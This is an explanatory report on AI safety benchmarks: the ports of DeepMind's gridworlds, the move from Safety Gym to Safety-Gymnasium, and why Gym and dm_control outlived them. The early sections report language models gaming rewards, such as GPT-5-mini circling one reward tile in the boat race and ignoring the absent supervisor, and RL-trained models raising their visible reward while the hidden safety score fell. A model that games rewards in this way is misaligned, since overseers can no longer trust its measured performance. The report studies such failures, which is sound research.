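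Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser, a program that pursues one goal regardless of the damage. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier answers. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The paper presents selected examples and no overall failure rate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

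### Language models on the original grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reused DeepMind's nine original grids. The environments can already display their boards as text, so the researchers gave that text to four language models. They limited episodes to 50 steps instead of 100 to save computing time.

The prompts named the agent's symbol and the available actions but did not explain the goal, the rewards or the safety rules. The researchers wanted to stop models from recognising a published test and acting safely because of it. This makes the results harder to interpret, since a model that breaks an unstated rule may not know about it.

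In the absent-supervisor grid, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, a difference of 14.7. The researchers describe this as a systematic violation of the safety constraint, but they also report that the models preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there. The supervisor is absent about half the time and the penalty is 30 points, so an agent that always takes the short cut will have a gap of about 15. The models seem to have ignored the supervisor rather than exploited its absence, since an agent doing that would take the long way round when watched.

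A model could also appear safe because it misunderstood the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.27 on the off-switch grid, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect and had walked into it on purpose.

In the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao found GPT-5-mini moving back and forth over one reward tile, as DeepMind's designers had feared. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed proper laps and scored 48.42 on the hidden measure and 24.07 on the visible one. That visible score is close to perfect, because a lap takes eight steps and earns four points, so a boat can earn only about 25 in the port's 50-step episodes. The paper gives the maximum visible reward as about 50, which is misleading here because it applies to DeepMind's 100-step episodes.

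To test whether unclear instructions were to blame, the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that instructions were not the main problem, because the Thinking model did better without being told to. But the instruction still mattered, since it closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

Their training experiments are better evidence of reward gaming. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, smaller than those in their other experiments, directly on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Larger models and changes meant to encourage exploration did not solve the problem. A2C and Rainbow had failed in much the same way in 2017, so the old grids can still reveal the fault they were built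 to show, even in language models, which their designers did not test.

### Why there was no single successor

The best-supported explanation is that the gridworlds are easy to port. DeepMind's repository is tiny, and the compressed Gymnasium package is only about 19 kilobytes. A researcher who needs one grid in a new format can adapt it without waiting for a maintainer. Safety Gym needed its whole connection to the simulator replaced, so it made more sense for one group to do the work for everyone.

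Reasonable evidence also suggests that researchers treated the gridworlds more as illustrations than as a competition. In *TanksWorld*, Rivera, Lyons and colleagues (2020) at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory called the gridworlds' minimalism "useful for illustration" but wanted more realistic challenges. They built a new environment in which teams of tanks fight while trying to spare neutral vehicles. Pihlakas and the Turkish-American pair changed the maps, rewards or episode length to suit their own questions, whereas a leaderboard would have required everyone to run the same version.

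There is weaker evidence that a lack of funding explains the absence of a successor. Pihlakas received some support from the Foresight Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both fund AI safety work. A small budget limited the language-model tests, but there is no public sign that anyone proposed a full replacement and failed to get money for it.

There is clearer evidence of a shortage of contributors. The biological-alignment-benchmarks project page, *Biologically and economically aligned multi-objective multi-agent gridworld-based AI safety benchmarks*, credits Pihlakas with 94.6 percent of the benchmark code. *Unity Gridworlds*, a separate tool for designing grids with a mouse, also sought collaborators. Few people seem to have adopted Pihlakas's fork. About two years after the fork began, Ecosyste.ms' *levitation-opensource / ai-safety-gridworlds* listed it with six stars and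 no forks of its own.

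## Measured differences between the original environments and their successors

Nobody yet knows whether scores from Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are equivalent. The two suites share their main tasks and most of their default settings, but the Peking University group adjusted two of the three original robots and changed the connection to the simulator. No published study appears to measure how these changes affected scores. Most available comparisons test different versions of the learning algorithms instead.

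### Which changes affect the standard tasks

In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues list several faults in Safety Gym. Some of these faults concern options that are off by default, so the list overstates the differences between the two suites.

| Feature | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium | Likely effect on standard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Pseudo-lidar | Pseudo-lidar | None |
| Total cost per step | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | None |
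| Episode length | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | None |
| Stated range of observations | Unlimited | Partly corrected | None for most algorithms |
| Point and Car robots | Original | Adjusted | Unknown |
| Connection to MuJoCo | mujoco-py | DeepMind's package | Unknown |

The robot senses objects mainly through lidar, a ring of readings that each cover one direction. Safety Gym can calculate these readings in two ways. "Natural" lidar sends out simulated rays and records what they hit. "Pseudo-lidar" goes through the list of objects and calculates where each one is. A pseudo-lidar reading is 0 when nothing is in range and rises towards 1 as an object gets closer, so an object at 10 percent of the maximum distance gives 0.9.

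Only natural lidar failed to detect low objects. Ray and colleagues had made pseudo-lidar the default because it worked better for some kinds of object, and the *BaseTask* page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives the same default. The fault therefore has no effect on the standard tasks in either suite. It does affect custom Safety Gym environments built with natural lidar, where the robot could incur costs for touching objects it could not sense.

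The observation ranges matter even less, because they would affect an algorithm only if it used them to rescale its inputs. An environment normally specifies the lowest and highest value of each number it returns. Safety Gym gives every range as minus infinity to infinity, even for lidar readings, which are always between 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this causes no errors in the environment's behaviour, but they found it misleading and rewrote the code. The correction seems incomplete, since Safety-Gymnasium's documentation for the inherited *Goal* task gives the right range for each lidar reading but still lists the combined observation as unlimited.

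The new robot models are a more serious obstacle to comparison. Ji and colleagues adjusted Point and Car to stop them oscillating, but they report no scores from before and after the change. It is hard to guess even whether the change increased or reduced safety violations, because a steadier robot might brush against fewer vases or might learn to move faster and cross more hazard zones. Point and Car are used in 12 of Safety Gym's 18 benchmark environments.

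Ji and colleagues do not mention adjusting Doggo, the four-legged robot. If its model is unchanged, Doggo could help identify what causes differences between the suites. A difference on Doggo's tasks would suggest that the simulator or the surrounding code is responsible, while a difference only on the Point and Car tasks would suggest that the changes to those robots are.

### How the 0-or-1 cost can hide violations

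Safety Gym's Button tasks have three sources of cost: hazard zones, moving gremlins and wrong buttons. Suppose a robot enters a hazard zone, hits a gremlin and presses a wrong button in the same step, and does this on 20 steps of an episode. The cost limit is 25.

- With one total of 0 or 1 per step, the cost is 20 × 1 = 20, and the episode is within the limit.
- With each kind of violation counted separately, the cost is 20 × 3 = 60, and the episode is far over it.

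Both suites give 20 by default. Ji and colleagues criticise this way of counting, but Safety-Gymnasium leaves on the setting that produces it. Their criticism is still reasonable, because a robot already in a hazard zone gets no extra penalty for hitting a gremlin and so has no reason to avoid one until it leaves the zone.

Researchers can get the higher figure from Safety Gym without editing it. According to Ray and colleagues, the environment also returns a separate cost for each kind of violation, and these add up to 60. Switching off the 0-or-1 setting gives a third measure, because the costs can then reflect how serious each violation was. A paper that reports "cost" with a limit of 25 could therefore be using any of the three.

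### The SafePO comparison

The most detailed published comparison is in the Safety-Gymnasium paper. Ji and colleagues tested SafePO against OpenAI's safety-starter-agents and Gronauer's *RL-Safety-Algorithms* library on four navigation tasks and six Velocity tasks. Each result is an average over ten test rounds and at least three training runs, with a cost limit of 25.

The table shows the results for PointGoal1, the level 1 Goal task for the Point robot. Reward is relative to an unconstrained PPO agent, and cost is relative to the limit, so a cost above 1 is a failure. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO, and "Lag" marks the versions with an adjustable penalty.

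| Algorithm | SafePO: reward, cost | OpenAI: reward, cost | Gronauer: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78, 1.10 | 0.81, 1.99 | 0.28, 2.05 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.72, 0.91 | 0.65, 0.94 | 0.33, 0.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.66, 0.77 | Not tested |

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) exceeded the cost limit in all three libraries. Its average cost was about 27.5 in SafePO, slightly over the limit, and about 50 in the other two.

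These figures do not measure the difference between Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, because Ji and colleagues varied the algorithm's code and, as far as the paper indicates, used the same tasks for every library. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the older libraries. Gronauer tested and benchmarked his code in Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has different robots and a different simulator, so the code's settings may not have suited these tasks.

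The paper also scores each library by dividing its average reward by its average cost. For CPO, SafePO scores 0.56, OpenAI's code 0.27 and Gronauer's 0.17. This is a strange way to score a constrained problem, because an agent only has to keep its cost within the limit. An agent with half the permitted cost scores twice as high as one that earns the same reward and just meets the limit, even though both satisfy the constraint.

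### OmniSafe, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3

The same group checked OmniSafe, its larger library, against two popular general-purpose ones, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues give the purpose as confirming that their algorithms were credible. They used ordinary algorithms, which ignore costs, on the six Velocity tasks. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives these average rewards for PPO:

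| Robot | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 677 | 763 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 | 3,748 | 3,304 |

OmniSafe has the highest score for four of the six robots, but with TRPO, Stable-Baselines3 has the highest score for four. The widest gap is for plain policy gradient, one of the simplest RL algorithms, which scored 2,769 with Ant in OmniSafe and 145 in Tianshou. The table may contain a copying mistake, since it lists the same Tianshou average on Walker2d, 3,372.59, for two algorithms.

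Like the SafePO table, this one compares agent code and has no data on the older environments. It does show how much scores can differ in the same environment. Training time matters just as much. A second table on the same page lists a score of 9,116 for OmniSafe's PPO agent on Humanoid, eight times the figure above, but that is after ten million training steps, while the first table is probably for one million.

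### Comparing published scores across the suites

The published results for the two suites can still be put side by side. Ray and colleagues reported averages for the nine level 1 environments in Safety Gym, and the Safety-Gymnasium paper by Ji and colleagues reports scores for the same nine tasks. The 2023 figures below are averages of those scores.

Excess cost is how far an agent's cost exceeds the limit, divided by how far unconstrained PPO's cost exceeds it. On PointGoal1 in the newer suite, for example, the limit is 25, CPO had a cost of 27.44 and PPO had 48.20, so CPO's excess cost is (27.44 − 25) / (48.20 − 25), or about 0.11.

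| Algorithm | Reward, Safety Gym (2019) | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Excess cost, Safety Gym | Excess cost, Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The results for the two penalty methods look much the same in both suites, but those for CPO differ greatly. In 2019 it earned almost as much reward as an unconstrained agent and far exceeded the limit, while in 2023 it gave up more reward and came close to staying within it.

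The SafePO comparison suggests that the algorithm's code explains most of this. When Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's version of CPO on the four navigation tasks, its costs were 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit, while those of SafePO's version were 1.1 to 1.75 times the limit. OpenAI's code apparently behaved on the new tasks as it had on the original ones.

The agreement on the penalty methods is weak evidence that the environments are equivalent, because the two teams used different settings. For example, OpenAI gave every agent a neural network with 256 units per layer, while SafePO used 64 for Point and Car. Such differences could hide a real change in the environment as easily as they could create the appearance of one.

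The averages also depend heavily on one task, PointPush1. CPO got 2.22 times as much reward as PPO there, and another constrained algorithm got 5.3 times as much, even though PPO could ignore the costs. PPO evidently had not learned the task well, so it is a poor reference. Without PointPush1, CPO's average reward in the newer suite falls from 0.62 to 0.42.

### What a direct test would need

Isolating the effect of the environment would require running the same algorithm, with the same code and settings, on the same task in both suites. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for Safety Gym.

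FSRL's *Benchmarks* reports results from one library of safe RL algorithms, with its default settings, in both Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. But the tasks and robots differ as well as the simulators, so the results can't show which of them causes a difference in scores.

In studies of other environments, the Cardiff group found little or no difference after porting robot-arm tasks to PyBullet, as did Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael when they compared software releases. These results make it less likely that a new simulator version alone would greatly change Safety Gym's scores, but neither study tested a deliberate change to a robot.

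According to Gymnasium's notes on its own MuJoCo robots, the maintainers fixed a scoring error in version 5 of Hopper, a one-legged robot. The robot had received its bonus for staying upright even on the step when it fell. The episode normally ends at that step, so the error added one point to a score that can exceed 2,000. No such estimate exists for how the changes to Point and Car affect scores.

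A direct test would also need more training runs than these papers used, because the same algorithm can get very different results on the same task. On CarButton1, PPO-Lag had an average cost of 11.9 in SafePO, well within the limit, and 55.5 in OmniSafe, more than twice the limit. Both libraries come from the same Peking University group and use the same suite.

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed in each suite:

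n ≈ 16s² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This many runs would detect a real difference of that size about 80 percent of the time. OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 7.76 for CPO's cost on PointGoal1, so detecting a difference of 10 would take about ten runs per suite. PPO-Lag's standard deviation is 34.99, so the same test would take nearly 200 runs per suite. These numbers are rough because OmniSafe's standard deviations may include variation between test episodes as well as between training runs. CPO on PointGoal1 would still be a sensible place to start, but three runs would not be enough.

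### Whether to correct an old benchmark

Anyone who takes over a benchmark and finds an error must either correct it, which means new scores can't be compared with old ones, or let everyone keep measuring the wrong thing.

The best argument for correcting errors is that a safety benchmark should measure safety. If a robot can't sense the objects it is supposed to avoid, a high cost is weak evidence about the algorithm that controls it. Waiting makes the problem worse, because a later correction would put more published results out of date.

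The old scores may also not be worth much effort to protect. CPO's cost on PointGoal1 ranged from 27.5 to about 50 depending on whose code Ji and colleagues used. A careful researcher therefore has to rerun the older algorithms anyway, and it then matters little whether they run in the 2019 environment or a corrected one.

Rerunning the Safety Gym baselines takes a lot of compute. OpenAI trained five algorithms on 18 environments, three times each. Each run took ten million steps for a Point or Car agent and 100 million for a Doggo agent, for a total of 10.8 billion steps. Replacing only the PPO reference scores would take about 2.2 billion steps. A small group might reasonably prefer a flawed benchmark with published results to a better one without any. Ray and colleagues suggested a smaller set of six environments to reduce the compute needed, but even that includes one Doggo task.

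Another argument for leaving a benchmark alone is that people disagree about what counts as an error. The 0-or-1 cost was a deliberate choice, and Ubisoft's research summary *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends such costs because they make it easier to specify what an agent should do. With them, a limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps per episode. Ji and colleagues are right that 0-or-1 costs lose information, but their alternative, costs that depend on severity, requires somebody to decide how many gentle nudges are as bad as one hard collision.

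The right fix depends on the fault. Natural lidar was broken, and because it is optional, a maintainer can repair it without changing the standard scores. The cost signal doesn't need replacing, because researchers can report the separate costs alongside the usual total.

The robots are harder to fix because there is no correct amount of oscillation to restore. Ray and colleagues warned that they had partly tuned the robots' controls by hand and did not know whether their choices were best. Safety Gym loads each robot from its own description file, so a successor could include both the original Point and Car and the adjusted versions. Researchers could then use the old robots to check published results and the new ones for everything else.

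The new task names also help distinguish the successors from the originals, if people use them in full. The original task is `Safexp-PointGoal1-v0` and its successor is `SafetyPointGoal1-v0`, so there is no ambiguity in code. But papers tend to shorten the names, which can confuse readers. In the results tables of the Safety-Gymnasium paper, for example, the task appears only as "PointGoal1".

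## Comparing cases: why dm_control and Gym outlived Safety Gym

Two other suites from the same labs and years, dm_control and Gym, also relied on an ageing connection to MuJoCo, and both outlasted it. DeepMind still maintains dm_control, its collection of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI stopped maintaining Gym in 2020, but outside volunteers took it over and now develop it as Gymnasium. The histories of these two suites rule out several simple explanations for what happened to Safety Gym.

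### dm_control's steady releases

dm_control contains RL environments for simulated bodies, tools for building new ones from reusable parts, and a viewer. DeepMind created the repository on 29 December 2017, eight weeks after that of the gridworlds, according to Ecosyste.ms' *dm_control*. The package index piwheels' *dm-control* lists 53 releases from December 2019 to March 2026, with gaps of no more than seven months. The newest was then version 1.0.38. By 5 December 2026 the current version was 1.0.53, according to the PyPI page for DeepMind's *dm_control*.

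Much of this work is routine updating to keep dm_control compatible with new versions of the MuJoCo simulator. The release notes for version 1.0.22, reproduced on the security company Safety's *Dm-control* page, list only the new version number and a move to MuJoCo 3.2.1. MuJoCo's *Changelog* dates version 3.5.0 to 12 February 2026, and dm_control had a new release the next day.

DeepMind has also moved most of dm_control's code to the bindings in the official MuJoCo package, a change OpenAI never made to Safety Gym. The dm_control README warns that some older components remain. Installation can still fail on Python 3.13 and later. PyTorch's *Installing dm_control* describes a build error that occurs because labmaze, one of dm_control's dependencies, has prebuilt files only for older Python versions.

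DeepMind does not name the people who maintain dm_control today. Ten people wrote the 2020 paper on it, including Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool, who later announced the release of MuJoCo's source code. So some of the people who knew the suite best were also working on the simulator.

The evidence that DeepMind uses dm_control internally is indirect. The Robot Report describes MuJoCo as the favourite simulator of DeepMind's robotics team before the purchase, but that team could have used it without dm_control. Until 2022, DeepMind numbered dm_control releases by an internal revision count (for example, 0.0.425341097), so it probably kept the working code in its own systems and published copies. If so, fixes made for its staff also reached outside users.

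### How volunteers took over Gym

When OpenAI released Gym in 2016, Brockman and colleagues promised a growing collection of environments and a website where users could compare scores. According to *Announcing The Farama Foundation* (2022), the launch post of the nonprofit that volunteers later set up, OpenAI put few resources into Gym after that, and maintenance dwindled until it stopped in late 2020.

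Jordan Terry, who led the rescue, was a PhD candidate at the University of Maryland, according to Audible's podcast listing *Jordan Terry* (2022). Terry had created PettingZoo, the multi-agent interface, which thirteen people had spent a year building. In the process, they had created or standardised about 60 environments, so they had relevant experience and a reason to care about Gym's future.

OpenAI gave the group control of the Gym repository in early 2021. Terry announced this publicly on 27 July in *Plans for Future Maintenance of Gym* (jkterry1, 2021), promising to fix all the installation problems and clear a backlog of pull requests going back several years.

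Gym often failed to install correctly. Its package required software that it no longer used, and needless limits on the versions of other software caused failures on newer computers. Farama Foundation's *v0.19.0 Release Notes* describe the first release under Terry, which removed these requirements. The release also pinned atari-py, the connector to Gym's Atari games, to a version known to work, and corrected the rewards in FrozenLake, a simple grid game.

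Later releases changed the environments and the interface. According to Farama Foundation's *v0.21.0 Release Notes*, the volunteers fixed the physics of Pendulum, a balancing task, and gave it a new version number. They also repaired video recording and made Gym enforce the rule that an episode must start with a reset. Xuehai Pan, who later worked on Safety-Gymnasium, contributed a small fix to that release. The group built Gym's first full documentation website, wrote a tool that checks whether an environment follows the interface, and redesigned the `step` command.

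The volunteers also replaced mujoco-py. According to a copy of Gym's README on GitHub, version 4 of the MuJoCo tasks uses DeepMind's official package. Users can still install the old versions, but nobody maintains them. Safety Gym needed the same conversion, and the volunteers' work shows that it was possible without help from OpenAI's engineers.

Not all of their work aged well, since Gym 0.21.0, which modern installers reject, was one of their releases.

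### Why they forked a project they already ran

In October 2022, after about 18 months in charge of Gym, the volunteers forked it and moved their work to the fork. OpenAI had let them run the original repository but still owned it. According to the Farama Foundation's launch post, the volunteers wanted a neutral organisation to look after an interface that a whole field depended on, and they needed additional permissions to improve how they developed and released the software.

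According to the same post, individuals or small groups owned most RL environments, so upkeep could stop whenever one person quit or one company closed. The post argues that forking, the usual remedy, works poorly for environments because researchers all need to run the same version, and competing forks would give them several. The gridworlds have already split in this way.

Gymnasium avoided this problem because it replaced Gym instead of competing with it. Its first version, 0.26.2, was essentially identical to Gym 0.26.2, and most users had to change only one line of code. Large projects such as CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 had already agreed to switch. Farama also understood that OpenAI had no plans to develop Gym further. Gym's README, as quoted in a GitHub issue, now includes an instruction for users to move to Gymnasium as soon as they can.

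Relying on one central maintainer is also risky because its decisions affect everyone. The redesign of `step` was an improvement, but it broke old environments throughout the field, including Safety Gym. Farama has an interest in arguing for central maintenance, but its argument is still a good one for benchmarks, where a shared flaw often does less harm than several slightly different fixes.

The original Gym repository, by Brockman and colleagues, remains popular, although its last release was 0.26.2, according to OpenAI's *Releases*. In June 2026 it had 35,175 stars, about 60 times as many as Safety Gym.

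### Farama's staff, money and projects

Farama is much larger than it was in 2022, but it still relies heavily on people with other jobs. In November 2026 its *About* page listed 12 core members and more than 800 contributors. An older, undated copy of its *Team* page lists 19 core members, only one of whom, Terry, has Farama as an employer. Most of the others were at universities or technology companies. Mark Towers, who managed Gymnasium, was at the University of Southampton.

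The foundation is a registered US charity, so donations are tax-deductible. Volunteers had done all its work up to the launch, and it asked for money to employ its main developers full time. Four years later it was still asking for donations for full-time engineering.

No published total exists for the Farama Foundation's income. Its *Donations* page offers annual tiers from $10,000 to more than $150,000. Donors at $50,000 get priority help with bugs, and those at the top tier can put their company's name in a maintainer's job title. The page names eight major donors: Hugging Face, Google, Comet, Weights & Biases, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, AILive and the programmer John Carmack. OpenAI is not on the list. If each donor gave the minimum of $10,000 once, the total would be $80,000, but some may have given far more, and others may have given computing services instead of cash.

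Small donations appear to bring in little. In June 2026 the Farama Foundation's Liberapay page showed an income of $1.00 a week from one patron. Nine sponsors had given through GitHub by June 2024, according to the foundation's page there, which describes the money as pay for the team. The foundation's home page listed 431 million installations of its software by May 2026. Automated tests account for an unknown share of those, but far more people clearly benefit from the software than pay for it.

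In June 2026, none of the 23 projects on Farama's list was a safety suite. The list had three core libraries, ten "mature" projects that meet Farama's standards, and ten "incubating" projects that are still being worked on. Farama Foundation's *Third-Party Environments* includes Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym, but with a warning that Farama does not maintain the listed environments and cannot guarantee that they work.

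HighwayEnv, a set of driving tasks, and stable-retro, a fork of OpenAI's Gym Retro, were once on that list, but Farama Foundation's *External Environments* now identifies both as Farama projects. There is no public sign that anyone offered Farama a safety suite or that Farama asked for one.

Safety-Gymnasium would need work before it could join the Farama Foundation as a mature project. The foundation's *Project Standards* call for the latest Gymnasium interface and, where dependencies allow, every supported version of Python. Safety-Gymnasium is well behind on both. The standards also list mujoco-py and PyBullet as unmaintained dependencies to replace. The original Safety Gym would have to drop mujoco-py, and the listing of PyBullet would be a problem for Bullet-Safety-Gym and safe-control-gym.

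Farama also prefers environments that are scientifically important or widely used, so it might reasonably have turned down a safety suite. Even if it accepted one, someone would still have to maintain it. HighwayEnv has its own maintainer, Edouard Leurent, whom the team page lists at Google DeepMind. Most other projects also have a named manager, usually with an outside job.

### Testing the explanations

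The table compares the three suites with the gridworlds. "Unknown" means that there is no clear public record.

| | dm_control | Gym | Safety Gym | AI Safety Gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | DeepMind still maintains it | Volunteers repaired it, then replaced it with Gymnasium | OpenAI stopped; a university group wrote a successor | DeepMind archived it; individuals wrote ports |
| In-house users | Probably DeepMind's robotics researchers | Unknown after 2020 | Unknown | DeepMind's safety researchers, at least until 2020 |
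| Named maintainers | None; DeepMind as a company | Jordan Terry from 2021, then a team | None | None |
| Outside users | 4,109 stars in June 2025; about 93,000 downloads a week in April 2026 | 35,175 stars; 43 million installations by October 2022 | 591 stars | 633 stars |
| Owner of the simulator or engine | Roboti, then DeepMind from 2021 | Various; only some tasks use MuJoCo | Roboti, then DeepMind from 2021 | DeepMind |
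| Legal home | DeepMind | OpenAI; Farama for Gymnasium | OpenAI | DeepMind |
| Known departures | Unknown | Greg Brockman stayed | Dario Amodei left around the end of 2020 | Jan Leike left soon afterwards |

The download figure for dm_control comes from DepScope's *dm-control*, a package index.

Which lab released an environment may explain part of the difference. OpenAI gave up Gym, Safety Gym, Roboschool, Gym Retro and mujoco-py, so it seems to have been generally unwilling to maintain old RL software. But the lab cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind maintained dm_control and archived the gridworlds.

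DeepMind was already maintaining dm_control before it bought MuJoCo, so the purchase does not explain dm_control's survival either. While Roboti still owned the simulator, DeepMind made 13 of the 53 dm_control releases that piwheels lists, or about 0.6 a month. From the day the purchase was announced to March 2026, it made about 0.8 a month. Owning the simulator probably made the work easier. But DeepMind also owned pycolab, the gridworlds' engine, and that did not keep the gridworlds going.

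Outside demand did not persuade OpenAI to continue either. Gym was probably the most widely used RL library in the world when OpenAI stopped maintaining it. Popularity seems to matter more for whether someone else takes over, because a larger group of users is more likely to include someone able and willing to do it. But there is no clear threshold. Gymnasium-Robotics, a mature Farama project, had only 888 stars in April 2026, according to a copy of the Farama Foundation's GitHub page. That is not many more than Safety Gym has.

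Staff departures are a weak explanation on this evidence. Amodei was one of Safety Gym's three authors and Leike was the first author of the gridworlds paper, but neither is known to have done routine maintenance. Brockman, the first author of the Gym paper, stayed at OpenAI while maintenance of Gym lapsed. The departure of a less famous engineer who knew the code may matter more, but outsiders would rarely hear about it.

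Volunteers made most of the urgent repairs to Gym in 2021 and 2022, while OpenAI still owned the project and before they announced the Farama Foundation, so the nonprofit was not what rescued it. The volunteers needed OpenAI's permission and enough people to do the work. Farama may matter more in the long term, because its standards require each package to have several owners, so that the others still have access if one leaves.

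The labs' behaviour best fits the explanation that they maintained the tools they used themselves. DeepMind's robotics team relied on MuJoCo, and DeepMind kept dm_control up to date with it. DeepMind's updates to the gridworlds, which included environments for its own papers, ended in 2020. OpenAI had called mujoco-py a core tool for its robotics research, but it gave up that research in October 2020, around the time Gym's maintenance stopped. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its safety researchers were still using Safety Gym by then.

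A similar explanation fits the outsiders, who also had a use for the software they maintained. Terry's group had built PettingZoo on Gym's ideas and needed a well-maintained standard, and the Peking University group needed a benchmark for its algorithms. Gym had an advantage because so much other code connected to it. When Gym broke, the developers of other libraries had a problem, whereas a fault in Safety Gym mainly affected the people running its tasks.

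### Atari and Gym Retro

The Arcade Learning Environment, an academic project from the early 2010s that lets agents play Atari games, helps test the idea that Gym survived because it was an interface. Like Safety Gym, it is mainly a set of tasks, yet it is still in use and is now one of Farama's incubating projects. It also shows that an environment can survive an outdated connector. Gym connected to the Atari games through atari-py, which the volunteers pinned only until they could switch to a newer package, ale-py. They had their own reason to do this work, because PettingZoo had added support for multiplayer Atari games.

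Gym Retro is closer to Safety Gym because it came from the same lab and is also a set of tasks that little other software depends on. According to the Farama Foundation's *Third-party Environments*, outsiders forked it as stable-retro because OpenAI no longer maintained it, and invited contributions of new games and features. A set of tasks can therefore find new maintainers even if it isn't an interface.

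Safety Gym also found contributors for a time. Its history diverged from Gym Retro's later, when stable-retro joined Farama and Safety-Gymnasium did not. Retro games may attract more hobbyists than constrained RL does, and hobbyists can add a favourite game without caring whether it leads to a publication. This is speculation, but it would explain why stable-retro kept finding contributors while Safety-Gymnasium depended on a single research group.

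### What so few cases cannot establish

The table lists six possible causes. Even if each were a simple yes or no, they would allow 64 combinations, and these histories cover only a handful. Several causes also occur together. dm_control had many outside users, probably had in-house users, and later had an owner that controlled the simulator, so its survival cannot show which of these it needed.

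Another problem with the usage figures is that most of them date from after the projects had survived or been abandoned. People are more likely to adopt software that works, so dm_control's downloads are partly a result of its maintenance. Gym is the clearest exception, since it was already popular when OpenAI stopped maintaining it.

Explaining DeepMind's maintenance of dm_control by its in-house use is circular if the only evidence of that use is the maintenance itself. Independent evidence would have to come from the labs, for example from records of which internal projects imported each suite in 2020.

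The cases are also not independent, because Terry's group was involved with Gym and PettingZoo, and its foundation later took in the Atari environment and stable-retro. If Terry had chosen another thesis topic, several of these projects might have fared worse, and someone comparing them today would find different causes.

A better study would start with every RL environment that OpenAI and DeepMind released between 2016 and 2020, including the obscure ones. It would record each suite's users, maintainers and dependencies at the end of 2020, then check which suites still had working, maintained versions five years later. Nobody appears to have done this. For now, the most plausible explanation is that dm_control lasted because DeepMind needed it in-house, and Gym lasted because a capable group needed it and had OpenAI's permission to maintain it.

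## Engineering practices that keep environments running

Maintainers have to keep an environment installable and its scores comparable with earlier ones. These aims often conflict, because updating dependencies to keep old code installable can change how a task behaves.

### Pins, lock files and containers

Exact pins, like Safety-Gymnasium's, protect the scores, but they usually cover only the packages a project uses directly, not those packages' own dependencies. A lock file records the exact version of every package in a working installation, including those dependencies. It takes a minute to create, but users get no security fixes until somebody updates it, and it makes the project even harder to install alongside newer software.

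Some projects compromise by allowing a range of versions. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for Gymnasium-Robotics, a collection of robot tasks, list a limit of `mujoco<3.0`, which let users install small updates to the simulator but kept out the next major version until a maintainer could test it. A range with no upper limit is riskier. SafeLife, a safety suite from the Partnership on AI, pins one package exactly but accepts Gym 0.12.5 or anything later, according to its setup file on GitHub, so a new user can end up with Gym 0.26, which expects a different `step` command.

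Containers preserve more than version pins do, because they include system libraries as well as Python packages. seals' *Installation Instructions* offer a ready-made Docker image for a suite that still needs MuJoCo 1.5, so users can skip the hardest part of the installation. Saving the finished image as well as the Dockerfile is important, because building from the Dockerfile downloads software that may later disappear or change. According to *EnvAgent* (2026), which introduces AI agents that build Docker environments, developers have to maintain these environments as dependencies change.

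A container still uses the host computer's operating-system kernel and graphics driver, so an old image may not work with a new graphics card. A container also isn't enough when a new algorithm needs Python 3.11 and the old environment it trains in needs Python 3.8. The user can run the environment in the container and the algorithm outside it, but then has to write code to pass actions and observations between them, and this exchange slows training.

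### How a task changed under the same name

The four-legged Ant is one of Gym's standard robot tasks. In versions 2 and 3, its observation has 111 numbers, 84 of which describe the forces on its body from contact with the ground. In June 2019, the GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that all 84 were always zero. Another user in the thread found the cause in the simulator's changelog. MuJoCo 2.0 no longer calculated these forces unless a program requested them.

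The timeline compares a researcher who pinned MuJoCo 1.5 in 2018 with one who accepted each new version.

| Date | What changed | Exact pin | Loose requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | MuJoCo 2.0 stops calculating contact forces by default | Ant reports real forces | Ant runs but reports zeros |
| From June 2019 | Gym's maintainers restrict the tasks to older MuJoCo | No change | The researcher has to override Gym's requirements to keep MuJoCo 2.0 |
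| 2022 | Gym adds version 4, which uses DeepMind's connector | Old scores remain reproducible | The researcher can switch, but needs new baselines |
| October 2024 | Gymnasium adds version 5, with corrected rewards | Old errors remain too | The researcher needs new baselines again |
| June 2025 | Gymnasium supports Python 3.13 and moves versions 2 and 3 to another package | The researcher can't use Python 3.13 | The researcher can use Python 3.13 with version 4 or 5 |

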